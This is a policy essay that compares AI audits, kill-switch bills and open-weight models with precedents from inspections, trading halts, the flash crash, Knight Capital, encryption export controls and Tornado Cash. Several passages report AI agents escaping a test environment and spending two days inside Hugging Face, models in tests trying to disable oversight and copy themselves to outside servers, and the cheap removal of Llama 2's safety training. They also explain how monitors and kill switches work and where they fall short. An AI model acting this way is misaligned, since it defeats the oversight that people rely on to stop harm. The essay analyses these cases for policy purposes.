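Neither law requires anyone to have an audit. SB 813 was originally meant to make developers want one. Ball's paper proposes that government-authorised private bodies should certify developers that meet a high standard of care, and that certified developers should not have to pay when customers misuse their models. An early version of SB 813 offered a similar legal defence, but this was dropped from the final law. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, an audit under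 the final law is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

That is a better rule for victims, because a careless auditor cannot take away their right to compensation. It also gives developers less reason to volunteer for an audit. An audit might help a developer in court, but if it found a weakness that the developer then ignored, the victim's lawyers could use it as evidence against the developer.

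### Two experiments on inspection

There is good evidence from other industries that checking companies before an accident can work, and that the result depends on how the checking is organised.

California's workplace safety agency used to choose some businesses in dangerous industries for inspection at random. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson used this natural experiment to compare 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that had been eligible but not chosen (*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, 2012). Injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4 per cent relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent. The researchers found no sign that inspection reduced employment or sales, or drove firms out of business.

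This is encouraging for anyone who fears that safety rules must cripple an industry. But the inspectors knew what to look for, since a missing guard on a saw is visibly dangerous. They also worked for a state agency that could fine the employer, and injuries were common enough for researchers to measure the improvement. Nobody could show in this way that AI audits prevent disasters, because there are five to ten frontier developers and no catastrophes to count. If developers had to report every smaller failure, such as an agent getting out of its test environment, researchers could at least count those.

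The second experiment concerned who pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, large polluting factories had to have an annual audit, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement on 233 of 473 factories over two years. They assigned auditors to these factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians checked some of the auditors' measurements by repeating them, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate reports.

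Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but independent measurements put the true figure at 59 per cent. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory that was breaking the limit. In response, the factories cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average. Because the experiment changed several things together, it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment alone.

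Suppose an AI developer pays an auditor $2 million a year, and the auditor expects to keep the contract for another four years if its report is favourable. An honest but unfavourable report would cost the auditor $8 million. If the state rechecks one audit in five and catches every false report it rechecks, the penalty has to exceed $40 million to make lying unprofitable. If the state instead assigns auditors at random each year, an unfavourable report loses the auditor no future business, and a much smaller penalty is enough.

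California's new laws forbid auditors to have interests that would impair their objectivity, but the laws do not appear to stop a developer from choosing and paying its auditor, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The federal FRONTIER Act would have the same weakness, though a lenient verifier could lose its licence. Assigning auditors at random would be difficult while only a few organisations know how to test a frontier model, but paying them from a common fund would be fairly easy to arrange, since all the developers could contribute.

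More inspections do not always help. In a parallel experiment in Gujarat, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same four researchers had the regulator inspect some factories about twice as often, and average pollution hardly changed. The regulator was already targeting the worst polluters, so the extra visits went mostly to factories where it had less to find. An AI regulator with few staff should probably examine a few things closely, such as tests in which models attack computers, instead of collecting longer reports about everything.

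### Eighteen months in AI development

Illinois's audits begin about 18 months after the governor signed the law. One way to judge this delay is against the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures this length as the time skilled people need for tasks that a model completes in 50% of attempts. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Some later estimates for recent models put the doubling time closer to four months.

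If it doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it has grown by a factor of

$$2^{t/d}.$$

With *t* = 18 and *d* = 4, there are four and a half doublings, so the length grows about 23 times. If a model could do an hour's work when the governor signed the law, its successors could do almost three working days' work by the first audit. With a doubling time of seven months, the length grows only about six times.

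The measure has serious limits. Most of the tasks involve software and have clear right answers, unlike most work. A model that succeeds half the time is too unreliable for many jobs, and the tasks it can complete 80 per cent of the time are several times shorter. The best models now finish so many of METR's tasks that too few long ones are left to measure them accurately. The ability to complete longer tasks also does not make a model proportionally more dangerous.

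Even so, the delay would ruin a law that listed the dangerous abilities of mid-2026 and required auditors to look for them. It does much less damage to a law that requires companies to write, update and follow a safety framework, because the auditor can check whichever version is in force at the time of the audit. This is the best reason for laws like SB 53 to leave the details to developers, even though developers may be tempted to promise very little.

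Annual audits will have the same problem once they begin. At four months per doubling, the length of task models can complete grows eightfold between audits, so a clean report in January may cover models that the company has replaced by summer. Nine days after signing the auditing laws, Newsom ordered state officials to study placing verifiers permanently inside developers' offices, requiring a government-checked "kill switch", and extending incident reports to loss of control. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that the recommendations California unveiled on 18 November include continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies. An on-site verifier could notice within days that a company had stopped following its framework, but an agent could escape within minutes during a test.

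## Fast software: automated stock trading

Long before AI developers did, stock exchanges had to deal with software that acts faster than its supervisors can react. In 2010 and 2012, trading programs caused two accidents in the United States that each lasted less than an hour. Regulators now require automatic checks, some of which take a fraction of a second.

### The flash crash

Share prices in New York were already falling on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, partly because of worries about Greece. At 2:32 pm an investment firm began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a further fall. An E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the firm used a program that set the rate of selling at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume,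 whatever the price.

High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and resell within seconds or minutes, bought many of the contracts and traded them with each other. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. If 100,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would try to sell 9,000 in the next. If trading among these computers doubled the volume, it would try to sell 18,000, even though there were no more real buyers than before.

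FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the E-mini fell 5 per cent in about four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers automatically paused trading in it for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange did not match them (IFM 2011). The price then steadied and began to recover.

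Trading in individual shares was still disrupted. Many firms had programmed their systems to stop trading when prices moved too far, and so many stopped at once that some shares had almost no buyers or sellers left. Only placeholder quotes remained, at prices nobody was expected to accept. Kiplinger's *Lessons from the May 6 Flash Crash* reports trades at a penny or less and at $100,000.

On May 6, 2010, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier, according to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulators of futures and shares. The exchanges cancelled these trades after the market closed, but a sale at half the earlier price stood, because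 a 50 per cent drop was below the cut-off. The main indices ended the day about 3 per cent down.

People still disagree about the cause. The regulators focused on the large seller, but in April 2015 the Justice Department charged a trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with fraud and market manipulation, according to Encyclopedia.pub. Shortly before the crash, he had placed thousands of E-mini orders that he planned to cancel. The exchange's computers paused the market within minutes of the steepest fall, but prosecutors took nearly five years to charge anyone.

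### Knight Capital

Before the crash, some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange without checking them. In November 2010 the SEC adopted the market access rule, which requires brokers to block orders that look mistaken or that would put too much money at risk. Most of it took effect in July 2011. A year later, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares, broke the rule and nearly put itself out of business.

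The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) reports that in late July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the market, but missed the eighth. That server still held a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 programmers had moved the part that counted the shares bought or sold, so the function would keep sending orders after it had traded enough. The new code used the same signal that had once switched the old function on.

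When the market opened on 1 August, customers' orders carrying that signal reached the eighth server. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 small orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost over $460 million closing these positions. The exchanges cancelled its trades in only six stocks. Knight survived because investors put in $400 million within days.

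Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Senior staff then watched the position grow on a monitoring tool that could not stop orders and did not show the limits. Trying to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers malfunction too.

If an accident does damage at a steady rate *r* until somebody stops it after a time *t*, the total harm is

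$$H = r \times t.$$

Knight lost roughly $10 million a minute, so even if a better-trained team had found the fault in ten minutes, the firm would still have lost about $100 million. An automatic limit would have cut *t* much further. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but had not connected it to any system that could block orders. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a working limit would have stopped the trading almost at once.

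Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case the SEC (2013) brought under the market access rule. It neither admitted nor denied the findings, and it had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The penalty added less than 3 per cent to the accident's cost. A much larger one would probably have made little difference, because penalties do little to deter mistakes that a firm does not know it is making. Knight already had hundreds of millions of dollars of its own money at stake and still did not ask a second technician to check the installation.

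The market access rule was in force but did not prevent the accident either. Knight's compliance staff had listed the firm's existing controls and concluded that the firm complied, without asking what would happen if the software that sent the orders failed. When a rule requires automatic checks, someone also has to find out whether those checks work.

### The checks an order must pass

An order to buy or sell shares in the United States now meets several checks.

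1. Before the order leaves the broker, the broker's computers compare it with limits on price, size and the money at risk. They reject it if it breaks a limit or appears to be a duplicate.
2. The exchange compares the price with a band around the average of the previous five minutes, usually 5 per cent either way for large companies. Nobody can trade outside the band. If the price is stuck at the edge for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.
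3. If the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, all the exchanges stop for 15 minutes. They stop for another 15 at 13 per cent, and close for the day at 20.
4. After a trade, the exchange can cancel it if the price was clearly a mistake.

Market-wide halts existed before 2010, but they did not stop the flash crash. The first threshold was a 10 per cent fall, and it did not apply after 2:30 pm. The exchanges introduced the price bands and the lower thresholds in 2013.

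Price bands and halts would have been only a partial defence against Knight's errors, because they react to prices. Only 37 of the 154 stocks moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight dominated trading in them. The broker's check matters most for such errors, because it can detect that 212 orders have turned into millions.

The European Union's rules, in force since January 2018, deal more directly with Knight's other failures. A firm must test a trading algorithm away from the live market, then introduce it with limits on what it can trade. Its monitoring must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. The firm must also have a kill function that can immediately cancel all its outstanding orders on every exchange.

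An accident in 2022 suggests automatic blocks are more reliable than warnings. It happened in London, where the European rules still applied in substance after Brexit. A Citigroup trader meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. They also produced 711 warnings, which the trader could dismiss without reading them all. The bank sold $1.4 billion of shares before he cancelled the order, and British regulators later fined it £61.6 million.

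### Whether halts work

The best evidence for halts from the flash crash is that prices began to rebound at the five-second pause, according to slides the CFTC and SEC (2010) presented that month. One event cannot show what would have happened without the pause, but a pause could plausibly stop a loop in which programs react mainly to each other, because it gives people and slower programs time to notice that prices are too low.

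Trading halts are less useful when prices fall for good reason. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the American stock market fell 7 per cent on four days, triggering a halt each time. Trading resumed in an orderly way and losses never reached the 13 per cent threshold for a second halt, but the S&P 500 still closed 12 per cent down on one of those days.

Trading halts can also do harm. When the market approaches a halt, traders who want to sell have a reason to do so before it closes, which economists call the magnet effect. China introduced market-wide halts on 4 January 2016, with a 15-minute pause after a 5 per cent fall and closure for the day at 7 per cent. The market closed early that day, and on 7 January it closed within half an hour of opening. The authorities suspended the halts that evening. The two thresholds were so close together that the first pause served as a warning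 to sell before the market closed for the day.

A halt in one place can also cause trouble elsewhere. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds. Traders then struggled to value funds that held the paused shares, and the prices of some funds fell much further than the value of their holdings. In the flash crash, firms sensibly protected themselves by withdrawing their software, but together they removed the buyers that everyone else needed.

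Cancelling trades also has a drawback. According to the regulators' report, as quoted by Benzinga, traders may be less willing to trade if they are unsure which trades will stand. These problems justify setting thresholds carefully and agreeing on them in advance, but they are a weak argument for having no thresholds.

### Choke points for AI agents

Regulators set the limits in advance and required computers at brokers and exchanges to apply them, instead of making their own staff faster. They put the checks there because software can trade on a stock exchange only through a broker and the exchange's own machines.

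The servers that run hosted AI models are a similar choke point, where the developer can automatically check what an agent is doing, slow it down or cut it off. An agent that spends money also needs a bank or card company, and these already block suspicious payments in seconds. The speed of AI agents doesn't make such checks impossible. OpenAI's agents spent more than two days inside Hugging Face, far longer than an automatic check needs.

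Deciding what a check should look for is harder with AI agents than with stock trading. A broker can compare an order with a numerical limit, but the same computer commands may be an attack or an authorised security test. Suppose agents take 10 million actions a day on a developer's servers, and 100 of them belong to attacks. A monitor that catches 99 per cent of those and wrongly flags one harmless action in a thousand would raise 99 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones. The developer could not shut down the whole model each time, but it could pause the agent involved, much as an exchange pauses trading in one share, while a person or a slower program looks more closely.

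Unlike Knight's faulty software, AI agents may also try to hide or to stop people from switching them off. In a statement in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, points out that advanced models in controlled tests have tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. A check on such an agent has to run where the agent cannot alter it. Exchanges can do this because traders' software cannot access the exchange's controls, but an agent that writes and installs code for its developer may be working on the systems that monitor it.

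Cancellation is the safeguard that works least well on AI agents. Exchanges could undo the trades of 6 May because buyers and sellers did not exchange shares and money until three business days later. A company can restore deleted files from a backup, and a bank can sometimes reverse a payment, but nobody can take back stolen data once an agent has passed it on. The formula for Knight's loss also fails here, because an agent may do all the harm in one step, and stopping it a second later would not reduce the damage. One remedy would be to add a delay like the one in share trading, such as making agents wait a day before a large transfer goes through. The wait would be a minor inconvenience for a house purchase, but it would not prevent theft through a channel nobody is watching.

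Exchanges also know which broker sent each order, whereas a website often cannot tell which company's agent is visiting it, or whether the visitor is an agent at all. In September 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill that would have a federal standards agency write guidelines on tracking agents and verifying who built them (WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*). Such identification would help with agents whose makers cooperate, but websites could refuse other agents only if they could recognise them as agents.

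### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill would require the Department of Homeland Security to issue rules within 90 days of enactment. Companies would have to be able to stop running a model, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down completely.

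The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop. It applies to companies that offer such systems to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The department would have to update these definitions annually.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use its switch after a "covered incident". The term includes unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. It also includes an AI system interfering with a shutdown, hiding what it is doing from a monitor, or pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend. The Secretary could therefore issue an order before anyone had been harmed. The last category is so broad that it might cover trivial misbehaviour, though the order would have to be proportionate.

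The Secretary would first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and could later go to court, but the order would stay in effect while the Secretary reviewed the request. Disobeying the order would cost the company up to $20 million a day.

The bill resembles Europe's kill function for trading firms, but it does not itself require the automatic limits that stop a bad order before anyone needs the switch. A person would have to notice the incident, and companies would have 15 days to report it. The department must consider requiring graduated measures, starting with slowing a model down when there is evidence of a credible risk. It could include automatic limits among these measures, but would not have to.

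Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately against cyber intrusions. He is probably right about any incident that lasts less than a day. The bill would still ensure the company had a switch it could use on its own. Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 within hours in June, but no law requires every developer to be able to do the same.

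Thierer also fears "a sort of false baseline of safety", where companies meet the government's standard and stop there instead of competing to be safer. Knight's compliance review is a good example. But competition and the risk of ruin had not made Knight careful either, so the accident is a better argument for testing the switch than for leaving it out. The bill provides for an audit after the Secretary has ordered a shutdown, but by then it may be too late to discover that the switch does not work, so regular drills would be more useful.

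The bill's largest gap is that it covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face attack began in an internal test that used an unreleased model, yet Lieu's office claims that the bill addresses the problems this attack caused. A court might agree that the test ended when the agents left their controlled environment, but Congress could easily say so in the text. Tests often go wrong by affecting real systems. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its trading desks kept using data from a weekend test when the market opened on Monday.

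As of 26 November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants it passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January. It may have a better chance next year, because he will then join the leadership of the new Democratic majority.

Lieu has argued that the bill is urgent because of unauthorised hacking by advanced "closed-weight models" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026)), which are the ones a developer can switch off. It is unclear what the bill would require of a large company that both hosts a model and publishes its weights. If the company must be able to stop every copy, it could comply only by never publishing the weights. If it must be able to stop only the copies on its own servers, all downloaded copies could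 keep running after a shutdown.

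## Copyable software: encryption, Tornado Cash and open-weight models

American officials have twice tried to restrict software that its makers no longer controlled. In the 1990s they limited exports of encryption programs, and in 2022 they imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a program that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Neither attempt got rid of the software, but both changed how people used it.

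### Encryption under the arms export rules

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until late 1996, US export rules classed strong encryption software as a munition, so sending it abroad required a licence from the State Department.

In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that encrypted email on a personal computer. He hurried to finish it because the Senate was considering a bill that urged communications companies to give the government access to readable messages. Other people posted PGP on American computer networks that June, and it soon spread abroad. In 1993 the Customs Service began a criminal investigation into whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. A conviction would not have removed the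 copies already in circulation.

The rules also did not cover printed books. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995. Two years later, volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it, which broke no American law.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method and its source code, but the State Department told him he needed a licence. He challenged the rules in court in 1995. A federal judge ruled the next year that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment, and in May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel agreed, two to one, that the licensing rules were unconstitutional. The panel objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and that rejected applicants could not go to court.

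The Ninth Circuit withdrew that decision to rehear the case with more judges, but the government changed the rules first. The decision therefore never became binding precedent, though another appeals court held in 2000 that source code is protected speech.

Under the new rules of January 2000, companies could sell encryption products of any strength to customers in most countries after a single technical review. People who published source code only had to notify the government. Exports to a few embargoed countries remained illegal.

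The controls had worked quite well on companies. For much of the 1990s, mass-market software for export could generally use keys of only 40 bits. A key of *k* bits has 2ᵏ possible values, so an attacker trying every 40-bit key would have to try about 1.1 trillion. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, took eight days to break a message protected by the export version of the Netscape browser, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. The American version used 128-bit keys, which would have taken about 3 × 10²⁶ times as long to break this way. Netscape complied because it was a known company with a business to lose.

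The people whose messages the government most wanted to read, such as foreign spies and careful criminals, could use PGP or buy encryption from foreign companies. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. The controls mainly weakened the protection of ordinary customers, and the effects outlasted the rules. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could still make many websites fall back on the old export-strength encryption.

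American intelligence agencies may have gained several years in which much foreign traffic was easy to read. Outsiders cannot tell how valuable that was, so they cannot conclude that the controls failed completely. The controls delayed the spread of strong encryption in everyday products but did not keep it from anyone determined to have it.

### A program nobody could switch off

Tornado Cash runs on Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a public record of transactions that thousands of computers maintain together. The record shows which address paid which, so anyone who finds out that an address is yours can follow your spending. To avoid this, a Tornado Cash user pays a fixed amount, such as 100 ether (Ethereum's currency), into a pool and receives a secret code. The user can later use the code to withdraw the same amount to a new address. If 1,000 people have each paid in once, an observer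 has a one in a thousand chance of guessing whose money has come out.

The pools are smart contracts, programs stored on the blockchain that run automatically when someone uses them. According to Judge Willett's opinion in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the developers could at first change the pools, but they gave up that power in 2020 in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. This made at least 20 contracts permanently unalterable, and since then nobody has been able to remove them or block anyone from using them.

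Some users had good reasons for wanting privacy. One had donated to Ukraine's war effort and did not want Russian hackers to trace the donation to him. But thieves also used the pools. Reuters' *US scraps sanctions on Tornado Cash* cites the government's estimate that more than $7 billion was laundered, including over $455 million stolen by Lazarus, a hacking group backed by North Korea. The $7 billion figure is probably too high, since it is close to the total that had passed through Tornado Cash for any purpose.

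On 8 August 2022 the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) put the Tornado Cash website and 37 smart contracts on its sanctions list, which made it illegal for Americans to deal with them.

### How much use fell

*Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a study published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, provides the best measurement of the effect. It uses public records of transactions with Tornado Cash's ether pools from January 2020 to December 2023 to compare weekly use before and after the announcement.

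| Weekly average | Before the sanctions | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 | 74% |
| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 | 69% |
| New addresses making deposits | 297 | 70 | 76% |
| New addresses making withdrawals | 439 | 163 | 63% |

Deposits and withdrawals together fell by 72 per cent and stayed low until the end of the study. Use fell in all four pools, which take deposits of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 ether. The researchers say this was probably because the main Tornado Cash websites went offline, which made the smart contracts less convenient to use, and because some cryptocurrency exchanges began to block transactions with the listed addresses.

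The study has no comparison group, such as a similar service that was not sanctioned. The earlier period also includes the cryptocurrency boom of 2021, so the market's later slump probably explains part of the fall. But use dropped sharply right after the announcement, which is hard to explain without the sanctions. The data also do not show where users lived. Foreigners were often still free to use the service, so the figures do not show how many Americans complied.

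Users rushed to withdraw money after the sanctions, but it then built up in the pools again, and the three smaller pools held more on average than before the sanctions. Since each user hides among the other deposits, the people who stayed could still get a good deal of privacy.

The sanctions also put pressure on the companies that process transactions. A transaction takes effect only when it is added to the blockchain in a batch called a block. Specialised firms called builders assemble most blocks, and the 12 large builders in the study made 79 per cent. Several of these firms kept including Tornado Cash transactions for a year while users challenged the sanctions in court, but stopped in August 2023, when a judge upheld the sanctions. After that, nearly all the Tornado Cash transactions handled by the 12 builders went through one firm, Titan, which made 10.6 per cent of Ethereum's blocks.

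Brownworth and colleagues call this fragile, and Titan could have stopped too, but a boycott has to be almost complete to cause long delays. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, so a transaction that only a tenth of blocks would include waits about two minutes on average. At one block in a thousand, the average wait would be three hours and 20 minutes, which is not long for someone laundering stolen money.

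A fall in use also does not necessarily mean a fall in crime, because people with jobs and bank accounts have the most to lose from breaking sanctions and are likely to leave first. Lazarus moved to another mixing service, Sinbad, which the authorities were able to seize and shut down in November 2023 because somebody ran it. In March 2024, the analytics company Elliptic reported that Lazarus was using Tornado Cash again.

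### Code without an owner

Six Tornado Cash users sued the Treasury, and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for them on 26 November 2024. The main sanctions law lets the president block property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The court ruled that the unalterable smart contracts were not property, because nobody can own them or exclude others from using them (Greenberg Traurig's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code* (2024)). They were also not contracts in the legal sense, because there was no other party. The court did not consider them services, because running them takes no human effort (Sidley's *Fifth Circuit Issues Rare Finding* (2024)).

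Sidley notes that the ruling binds only the courts of the Fifth Circuit and covers only smart contracts that nobody can alter. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* adds that the reasoning would not seem to protect a network whose operators keep some control. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* warns that developers who keep the ability to upgrade their code may expose it to sanctions.

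This gives developers a bad incentive to give up control of their programs permanently. Doing so removes a legal risk, but it also leaves them unable to fix a fault or block a thief. Congress could correct this by letting the Treasury forbid Americans to use a program whether or not anyone owns it. Willett suggested that Congress might want to update the law.

The Treasury took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list on 21 March 2025. It presented this as its own decision, following a review of "novel legal and policy issues" (Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision*). Roman Semenov, one of the founders, stayed on the list, according to Blockhead's *Treasury Department Lifts Sanctions on Tornado Cash, Reaffirms Commitment to Cybersecurity* (2025).

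### Prosecuting the developers

Reed Smith's *The Fifth Circuit Limits OFAC's Ability to Sanction Crypto Transactions* points out that the ruling left prosecutors largely free to pursue people. Dutch police arrested one developer, Alexey Pertsev, in August 2022, and in May 2024 a court sentenced him to 64 months in prison for money laundering. He has appealed. The United States charged Semenov and a third developer, Roman Storm, in August 2023.

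In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The jury could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to violate sanctions. The sanctions charge rests on the claim that Storm kept operating Tornado Cash after the Treasury had listed it (Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm*). Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash* reports that the judge, Katherine Polk Failla, has set a retrial for 26 April 2027 on both charges, which together carry up to 40 years. As of August 2026, she had not decided whether to overturn the conviction for lack of evidence.

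The case may settle how far a developer is responsible for code he can no longer change. At a hearing in April 2026, Failla asked the prosecutor whether creating Tornado Cash was itself a crime. He said it was not, but that maintaining it could be (Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*). Prosecutors argue that Storm kept updating the service and collected millions in fees while knowing that sanctioned hackers used it. His lawyers reply that knowing about misuse does not prove criminal intent. A senior Justice Department official has said that writing code without bad intent is not a crime.

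Someone who runs a service himself is much easier to convict. In September 2026 another appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who operated the mixing service Bitcoin Fog (Keely 2026, *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*).

### What publishing a model makes irreversible

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses control of the file and can no longer see what people ask the model, close a misuser's account or make everyone install a safer version. It also cannot stop users from removing its safeguards. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish removed most of the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 models with less than $200 of computing. Users can also make a model more dangerous after publication by retraining it or connecting it to better tools.

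Earlier that year, Meta had learned how hard it is to take back model weights. In February 2023 it offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to take down copies, but people kept sharing the files directly.

Many users value these same losses of control. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patients' records to anyone, and outside researchers can study how the model works. A letter from the Commerce Department took Claude Fable 5 away from its users in one evening, which could not have happened with an open-weight model. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue for considering the marginal risk, meaning the risk an open model adds to what people could already do with search engines and existing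 software. That is the right comparison, but the marginal risk changes as models improve, and a developer who misjudges it cannot withdraw the weights.

A law against publishing dangerous weights would have to survive a challenge like Bernstein's. The government would have a better case than it had in the 1990s. The judges who sided with Bernstein did so partly because programmers read source code and use it to exchange ideas, but nobody reads the weights of a large model. A licensing law could also strengthen the government's case by setting deadlines and allowing appeals to a court. But researchers do learn from published weights, and no court appears to have decided whether publishing them is speech.

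Open-weight models, like encryption products, are developed abroad as well as in the United States. Many of the best now come from Chinese companies, which American law cannot stop from publishing them. An American ban would reduce the number of dangerous models only if American developers would otherwise have published them first, or if other countries agreed to the same ban.

### What still limits the use of a published model

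PGP ran on any home computer, but the largest AI models need far more memory than a typical one has. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, needs about 1,000 gigabytes, while a good gaming graphics card has around 32. Compressing the weights to half a byte each loses some quality and still leaves 500 gigabytes. Most people who want to run such a model therefore rent a server, for perhaps a few tens of dollars an hour. That is affordable for one copy, but running as many agents as attacked Hugging Face would take much more hardware.

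This gives states some of the leverage they had over Tornado Cash. They can require companies that rent out computers to check their customers, and they can order websites to remove models they host. A site facing penalties may go further than the law requires. GitHub, which hosts software projects, took down Tornado Cash's code and suspended its developers' accounts within hours of the sanctions. It restored the code only after the Treasury explained that Americans could still publish it. Removing safeguards and setting up agents also takes some expertise, which limits who can do it, though AI systems increasingly help with this.

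But states have less leverage over open-weight models than the 72 per cent fall suggests. Tornado Cash needs other people to process every transaction, whereas someone with their own hardware can run a downloaded model offline. Tornado Cash also needs a crowd, so it becomes slightly less useful with each user who leaves, while a model works equally well however many people use it.

Penalties on users and intermediaries are therefore most useful against harms that grow with the number of people involved. Cutting the number of people who make fake pornographic images by 72 per cent would probably prevent a great deal of harm. The same penalties would do much less against a single group trying to make a biological weapon, because such a group would be among the last to be deterred.

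### How far open models trail

Time is another limit, because open-weight models reach new abilities later than hosted ones, which gives defenders a chance to prepare.

In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that open-weight models matched the best closed models after about three months on average. Earlier that year, it had estimated that models small enough to run on a single gaming graphics card caught up within about a year. Open models were still behind in autumn 2026. Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, claimed a score of 46.3 for its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. In late September, the best hosted model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58.

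A gap in points does not translate directly into a gap in months. Test scores may also make open models look closer than they are, because developers can train for well-known tests. But a weaker open model may be good enough for some purposes, as Anthropic argued in the dispute over Fable.

Three months is very little time, since a water company may need longer just to approve an update to its control systems. The lag is more useful for fixing a narrow problem, such as a set of known flaws in one widely used program, than for preparing a whole country for a new kind of attack.

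### Distillation and theft

A model kept on the developer's servers can still be copied through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. This can be cheap. In March 2023 researchers at Stanford paid less than $500 for 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model and used them to train a small model, Alpaca, that followed instructions in a similar way. Alpaca was much weaker than the best models of the time, but the project showed how much of a model's behaviour could be copied through an ordinary paid service.

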